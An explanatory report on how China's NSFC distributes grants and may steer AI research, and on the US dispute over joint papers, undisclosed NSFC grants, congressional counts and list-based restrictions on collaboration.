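Companies have some influence on academics. In mid-2025 the NSFC launched a joint fund that pays leading researchers to solve problems that private firms identify, according to CGTN's *China launches new fund to deepen integration of sci-tech, industrial innovation* (2025). Companies may also benefit indirectly by hiring people who trained on NSFC projects.

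### Who receives the grants

The NSFC's influence also depends on who can win its larger grants. *A Handful of Elite Universities Have Dominated China's Basic Science Funding*, a brief from SCCEI, a Stanford centre on the Chinese economy, summarizes a 2026 working paper by Ningjie Liu, Dongbo Shi and Jiyu Zhang. They collected records of all 746,732 NSFC grants from 1986 to 2023 and identified 405,318 individual scientists, using a model they trained to tell apart those who share a name.

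The title fits the large grants better than the total. Universities outside the elite tiers received 8 percent of grants in 1986 and 35 percent in 2023, while the share of the nine most prestigious universities fell from 22 to 12 percent. But about 40 elite universities still take roughly half the money in the Key Programs, which fund larger projects that the NSFC considers strategically important. (The brief gives the average Key Program award as 290,000 yuan, seven times an individual grant. That is probably a slip for 2.9 million, since 290,000 is less than the average General Program grant.)

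These figures cover all fields. Habibollahi Najaf Abadi and colleagues found that the top ten institutions received 23.4 percent of the funding from the NSFC's AI section from 2010 to 2019. The top ten recipients of the US NSF's AI-related awards received 18.2 percent, so AI funding was only somewhat more concentrated in China.

Scientists' need for the grants is more relevant to steering, since many institutions require them for tenure. According to SCCEI, China produced 2.4 new science and engineering doctorates in 2022 for every first-time recipient of NSFC funding. Scientists who need a grant have a strong reason to propose whatever they think reviewers will like, even when the rules let them choose any topic. This pressure could affect far more people than the funding calls do, but it would be much harder to detect because no document would list the favoured topics.

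### Steering or following

A funding call shows what the foundation intends to support, but not whether researchers changed direction in response. The selection rules for 2025 suggest that many winners did not need to change. Every applicant had to hold a senior post, and the larger grants required a good record of previous research. Such rules favour people who already work on the listed topics.

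The NSFC was also late to fund AI for science. Goodrich (2026) reports in *Inside China's "AI for Science" Strategy* that the scientist E Weinan coined the term in 2018 and Beijing had a dedicated institute by 2021, but the science ministry and the NSFC launched their joint initiative only in March 2023. Goodrich calls the approach "largely scientist-led, but then bureaucratized". This timeline is good evidence that the idea came from scientists, but the later funding may still have drawn in many researchers who would otherwise have worked on something else.

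The 2025 paper by NSFC staff goes further. It analyzes research topics from 2018 to 2024 and concludes that funded work both reflects the most active areas of research and has a "leading effect" on them. Topic trends alone cannot establish a leading effect. If funded projects and the wider field both turned to language models, the NSFC may have led the change, or everyone may have been reacting to the same breakthroughs.

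A study could also test for steering by comparing applicants who narrowly won funding with those who narrowly missed it, following their publications for several years before and after a call. If the call had an effect, the winners should have moved towards its topics more than the others. This comparison could understate the effect, because some unsuccessful applicants will have changed direction to apply. The study would therefore also need a comparison with similar researchers whose specialities the call left out.

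No one appears to have published such a test for the NSFC's AI calls. The records that Liu, Shi and Zhang assembled would make it easier to follow the winners, but the NSFC's public database lists only successful applications, so researchers would need the NSFC's cooperation to identify near-misses. They would also have to pool several rounds, because a single round is too small to yield a clear answer.

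A 2024 call would be a good test of whether NSFC funding steers research. NYU Shanghai's *2024 NSFC Special Program "Frontier Exploration in Data Science and Artificial Intelligence"* lists 12 research directions, across which the NSFC (2024) offered 10 to 15 two-year grants worth 35 million yuan in total. Three directions concerned AI governance and safety, including red-teaming (deliberately trying to make a model misbehave), aligning models with human values, and finding and correcting unfairness in their output. Because so few researchers in China were publishing on AI fairness in 2020, a move into that subject would be easier to detect than a move into computer vision. The projects are due to end in December 2026, and many of their papers have probably not been published yet.

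## The US dispute over papers that credit both American and Chinese funders

A paper by American and Chinese scientists may credit the NSFC alongside the US NSF or the Pentagon. Congressional investigators have counted tens of thousands of papers with US funding and Chinese co-authors, and argue that such work helps China's military. Universities and many scientists reply that a joint paper is poor evidence of harm. People in this dispute often conflate open collaboration with the concealment of grants, though the two raise different problems.

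### Who held the grants

In the simplest case, an American author has a US NSF grant, a Chinese co-author has an NSFC grant, and the paper credits both. Neither funder has necessarily paid anyone in the other country.

A single researcher, such as a professor with posts in both countries, can also hold both grants. US federal agencies require applicants to disclose their current and pending support, which lets the agencies check whether an NSFC project overlaps with the proposed one and whether the researcher has time for both. An applicant who leaves out an NSFC grant may be breaking US law.

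The acknowledgement may look the same in all three situations. A researcher who hid an NSFC grant from an American agency may still credit it in the paper, because the NSFC requires grant holders to do so. Only the application to the US agency can show whether the researcher concealed anything.

### Settlements over undisclosed grants

The clearest case involving the NSFC is Stanford's. In October 2023 the university agreed to pay $1.9 million over allegations that it had failed to disclose foreign support for 12 faculty members, according to the US Department of Justice's *Stanford University Agrees to Pay $1.9 Million to Resolve Allegations*. One allegedly had undisclosed funding connected with a job at Fudan University in Shanghai, and undisclosed funding from "a foreign government's national science foundation". Defino (2023), in *DOJ: Stanford FCA Case Involved Failures to Disclose Foreign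 Support From Seven Countries*, identifies that foundation as the NSFC.

The Fudan professor held seven of the 23 US awards at issue: four from the US NSF, two from the Army and one from the Air Force. Thomas Corcoran, a prosecutor who co-led the investigation, told Defino that this professor had the most undisclosed funding of the 12 people involved. He would not say how much of the payment was for each person, so it is impossible to tell how much Stanford paid over the NSFC grant alone. Stanford did not admit liability. The undisclosed support came from seven countries, including Germany, Japan and Israel, and Corcoran said the investigation had not begun with Chinese awards.

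In 2022, in one of its two settlements, Ohio State University paid $875,689 over allegations that a professor had not disclosed a job at a foreign public university, a place in a foreign talent programme (a state scheme to recruit experts from abroad) and a grant from a foreign government's "natural science foundation". That description fits the NSFC, but the US Department of Justice's *Ohio State University Pays Over $875,000 to Resolve Allegations* does not name the country.

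The second agreement, the US Department of Justice's *Settlement Agreement* of 31 August 2026, names China but not the NSFC. Ohio State agreed to pay $2.1 million, less an earlier repayment, over alleged Chinese affiliations and funding in one laboratory that worked on grants from NASA and the US NSF. According to the government, the university learned in 2019 that the laboratory's head had joined a Chinese talent programme, but did not tell the agencies until 2023. Ohio State denies the allegations, and a spokesperson told Higher Ed Dive that it had reported the matter voluntarily.

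Only the Stanford case can be tied to the NSFC by name, and it also involved a foreign job and other undisclosed money. The announcements of the Stanford settlement and the first Ohio State settlement do not mention AI.

### How investigators count shared papers

The largest counts come from the House Select Committee on the CCP, which the US House of Representatives set up to examine competition with China. *CCP on the Quad* (2024), a report by the committee's Republican staff, identified 8,829 papers from 2014 to 2024 that credited the Pentagon and had an author working for a Chinese institution. It found another 185 that credited US intelligence agencies. Similar searches found more than 30,000 papers for the US NSF and more than 70,000 for the whole US government.

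About 8 percent of the Pentagon papers (695) were on AI and autonomy, far fewer than on advanced materials (2,194) or biology (1,759). The yearly number of Pentagon papers had fallen since 2018, and staff expected just over 500 for 2024.

The committee was mainly concerned about the Chinese authors' employers and the possible military uses of the work. More than 2,000 papers had a co-author in what it calls China's defence research and industrial base. The committee treated Chinese funding as a secondary warning sign. In a table of six case studies, it marks five researchers as having received Chinese money but does not separate NSFC grants from other sources.

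The AI case study is mainly about the career of a professor at the University of California, Los Angeles, who received at least $30 million in US grants over three decades and joined several Chinese talent programmes. After returning to China in 2020, the professor founded a state-backed institute in Beijing to develop artificial general intelligence. The committee found at least seven recent papers by the institute's researchers that credited Pentagon research agencies. The professor's move probably brought far more expertise to China than those papers did, but a count of shared papers would barely reflect it.

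*Fox in the Henhouse* (2025), by the House Select Committee on the CCP, covers papers from June 2023 to June 2025. Staff again searched for papers with Pentagon funding and Chinese partners, then checked the partners' affiliations using mainly Chinese-language sources. They found about 1,400 papers, of which more than 700 involved China's defence base. The committee lists AI as a sensitive field but does not break down its headline figures by field.

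One of its case studies is a paper on Markov decision processes, a mathematical model of a series of decisions made under uncertainty. The American researchers had Navy, Army and NASA funding, and their co-authors included researchers at Beihang University, which has close military ties and has been on the US Commerce Department's Entity List since 2001. Exporters need a licence to send certain goods and technologies to organisations on that list. The Navy grant was for planning missions by swarms of autonomous systems. The committee objected to Beihang's involvement and the research's military uses, and also suspected a breach of the legal limits on NASA's cooperation with China.

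The committee's "more than half" figure is partly due to how it defines the defence base. The definition includes military universities and arms companies, but also about 60 leading universities, such as Tsinghua and Peking, that a state defence agency helps to supervise. A paper by a Tsinghua mathematician could count even if it had no military use.

The committee's figures for the 2025 report also vary. The press release from the House Select Committee on the CCP, *New Investigative Report Uncovers Billions in Taxpayer Money* (2025), puts the funding at more than $2.5 billion. The Republic's *Pentagon-funded research at colleges has aided the Chinese military* attributes that sum to some 700 grants, whereas the report's summary mentions over 300. The committee's chairman, John Moolenaar, later put the number of papers at about 2,400 in *Chairman Moolenaar's Opening Statement*. The $2.5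 billion appears to be the full value of the grants, which probably also paid for work with no Chinese partner, so it greatly overstates what the Pentagon spent on these collaborations.

*Containment Breach* (2025), a third investigation, by the House Select Committee on the CCP, found about 4,350 papers from the same two years that had US Energy Department support and involved Chinese partners.

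The Center for Research Security and Integrity (CRSI, 2026), a Virginia nonprofit, used a much narrower category, counting only papers written with laboratories that the Chinese government recognises as defence laboratories. It found 45 such laboratories with American partners and nearly 1,800 joint papers since 2019, about a third of which credited US federal funding. Dorothy Li's *Chinese Defense Labs Exploit Nearly $1 Billion in US Research Funds* (2026) lists AI as one of several topics, alongside radar and energetic materials.

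These reports are not fully independent of one another. CRSI's founder contributed data to *Fox in the Henhouse*, and COGR, an association of research universities, notes that one of the CRSI report's authors is also a lead investigator for the House committee.

"Shared Labs, Shared Harm", by the consultancy Strategy Risks, is the only one of these investigations devoted to AI. According to the Human Rights Foundation's *HRF-Sponsored Research Reveals Western Funding Ties to China's State-Backed AI Labs* (2025), two Chinese laboratories have written roughly 3,000 papers with overseas researchers since 2020. The foundation, a campaign group that paid for the research, is worried about surveillance. One laboratory's director came from the company that built a policing system used for mass detention in Xinjiang, and some of the joint work was about tracking people in crowds.

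The foundation says this laboratory "acknowledged funding" from the US NSF 13 times, the NIH three times and the US Navy once. The American co-authors more likely held these grants than the laboratory did, because the investigation itself found that Chinese laboratories are rarely direct recipients. Those 17 acknowledgements are also few compared with 3,000 papers, although they cover only one of the two laboratories.

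None of these investigations used an NSFC credit to select papers. They looked for American funding, a Chinese employer or both.

COGR objects to using such counts as evidence of collaboration, because a shared paper does not show how closely its authors worked together, and an author may have joined the listed institution after doing the research. COGR also notes that CRSI's data begin two years before the White House issued its main research security directive in January 2021, so they partly describe conduct under older rules. This criticism applies less to the committee's 2025 counts, which start in June 2023, though some of those papers will also have come from older projects.

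### Rules based on lists

US restrictions on collaboration mostly depend on whether a Chinese partner is on a government list, not on who funds the partner. A defence law for fiscal 2025 bars Pentagon-funded research with institutions on the "1286 list", named after the section of an earlier law that created it. In August 2026 the Pentagon said it would investigate whether 30 American universities were working with listed institutions. Peck (2026) reports in *Academic institutions sever foreign research ties to comply with Pentagon order* that the universities risked losing federal funding.

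The Pentagon announced the audit results on 19 October. All 30 universities had cut ties with "foreign entities of concern", and the audits had recorded more than 80 "termination-related actions", according to Newsroom America. The House Select Committee on the CCP's *Moolenaar: Pentagon Research Security Audits Protect U.S. Technological Dominance* (2026) describes these as more than 80 terminated collaborations, but the Pentagon's phrase could cover several steps to end one partnership.

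In October, Moolenaar asked the Pentagon to add 58 Chinese universities and 62 laboratories, some of which work on AI, to its list, according to AsiaOne's *Lawmaker calls for US research funding curbs on more Chinese schools* (2026). The request includes Tsinghua, one of China's leading universities for AI, so it could affect AI research far more than the present list does.

In July 2026, the US National Science Foundation (NSF) announced that researchers could no longer use its money to work with institutions on US restricted lists or with those institutions' employees. It had previously decided case by case whether to allow such work, according to *US National Science Foundation to ban projects with flagged Chinese institutions* (Quaggin, 2026).

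Moolenaar's Securing Innovation and Research from Adversaries (SIRA) Act would extend this approach to all federal research funding. The bill's definition of collaboration covers co-authorship, data sharing and joint supervision of students, according to the law firm Choate (2026). Members introduced it in both chambers in May 2026. The House version initially had six Republican co-sponsors and no Democrats, according to AIP's *Securing Innovation and Research from Adversaries Act of 2026* (2026). Congress had not passed it by mid-October, when the committee renewed its call for a vote.

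An earlier bill, the SAFE Research Act, went further. According to COGR, it would have denied federal funds to scientists who had worked within the previous five years with anyone "affiliated with a hostile foreign entity". Congress dropped the proposal from a defence bill after nearly 800 scholars protested.

None of these list-based rules makes an NSFC credit an offence or a reason to refuse funding. An American who used federal money to work with someone at a listed university could break them even if that person had no NSFC grant, and a project with an NSFC-funded scientist at an unlisted university could be allowed. An NSFC grant matters more directly when a US applicant holds it, because the applicant must disclose it and the agency can consider it when deciding whether to fund the project.

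### The case for a ban, and the objections

US policy has long left unclassified basic research largely unrestricted, on the theory that anyone can read the published results. The committee's main argument in *CCP on the Quad* is that researchers who work together also learn techniques that never appear in the paper. It adds that exporters need a licence to send certain technologies to a blacklisted university, while American professors may help the same university develop more advanced ones. The argument about unpublished techniques is persuasive for months of joint laboratory work but much less so for co-authors who only exchanged drafts, and the paper counts do not distinguish between the two.

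Opponents mainly object to the breadth of the bills. Ro Khanna, the committee's senior Democrat, told the journal *Science* that overly broad legislation could stifle legitimate, unclassified research and weaken America's ability to out-innovate China. Caroline Wagner, a science policy specialist at Ohio State, said the SIRA Act would coerce universities into abandoning existing partnerships. China's official *Science and Technology Daily* opposes the bill. A Chinese-language column in the newspaper relays both comments and cites a study in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, which found that American scientists affected by NIH inquiries into Chinese ties became less productive than their peers. The finding is evidence that scrutiny of Chinese ties can harm research, though the inquiries were not the same as a ban.

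Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House Science Committee, argued that the SAFE Research Act contradicted existing law. According to AIP, the act's ban on a "teaching relationship" with certain foreign institutions conflicted with exemptions in the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022. The Asian American Scholar Forum warned that vague rules could lead to biased enforcement that hurts scientists of Chinese descent most.

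In *Fox in the Henhouse*, the committee rejects the charge of discrimination, arguing that the Chinese government deliberately recruits people of Chinese heritage, while the US government acts against people for their conduct, not their ancestry. Even if the rules are not motivated by ancestry, they could disproportionately affect scientists of Chinese descent, who may be more likely to have colleagues in China.

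In *How to Stop China's Theft of Taxpayer-Funded Research* (2026), the House Select Committee on the CCP also rejects the objections that tighter rules would harm academic freedom, slow innovation or create too much paperwork, and that universities can police themselves. With the report, it released more than 700 pages of records from the US NSF's inspector general, covering undisclosed foreign posts, payments from Chinese institutions and places in talent programmes. These records are good evidence that universities have missed serious cases, but much weaker evidence for banning open collaboration, because better checks on disclosure could catch the same conduct.

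### How much an NSFC credit reveals

An NSFC credit is a poor way to find risky AI collaborations because it is so common. Suppose 100 of 1,000 collaborations between American and Chinese AI researchers pose a security risk. If the 1,000 credit the NSFC at the 70 percent rate of Chinese AI papers in the 2021 count, about 700 would have a credit. The table shows how well a credit would identify the risky collaborations, depending on how many of them have one. All the numbers except the 70 percent are invented.

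| Risky collaborations with a credit | Harmless collaborations with a credit | Chance that a credited collaboration is risky |
|---|---|---|
| 40 of 100 | 660 of 900 | 5.7% |
| 70 of 100 | 630 of 900 | 10.0% |
| 90 of 100 | 610 of 900 | 12.9% |
| 100 of 100 | 600 of 900 | 14.3% |

If risky and harmless collaborations credit the NSFC equally often, the chance that a credited collaboration is risky stays at 10 percent. Even if every risky collaboration credited the NSFC, an investigator who checked all the credited ones would examine six harmless collaborations for each risky one. Risky collaborations could also credit the NSFC less often than harmless ones, for instance if defence laboratories rely more on military money. No one appears to have measured how often each group credits it.

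Broad categories of institution have a similar weakness. About half the papers in *Fox in the Henhouse* involved the defence base, so papers in that group can be at most twice as likely to be risky as the report's average paper. CRSI's short list of defence laboratories could be far more informative. But Moolenaar argues that US taxpayers should not fund research with such institutions at all, whether or not a defence link points to some further harm, so statistics about risk cannot settle whether he is right.

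The prevalence of NSFC grants also does not excuse a researcher for hiding one. Corcoran told Defino that investigators look for duplication and for researchers who have promised more time than they have. An NSFC grant can cause either problem. Hiding a grant can also be unfair to competitors. Federal agents interviewed a professor at another university who had lost an award to the Stanford researcher with the Fudan post. The professor described struggling to keep working over the summer without it.

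In these cases, an NSFC credit can help investigators. If the paper gives a grant number, they can find out who held the grant and check whether that person declared it to the US agency.
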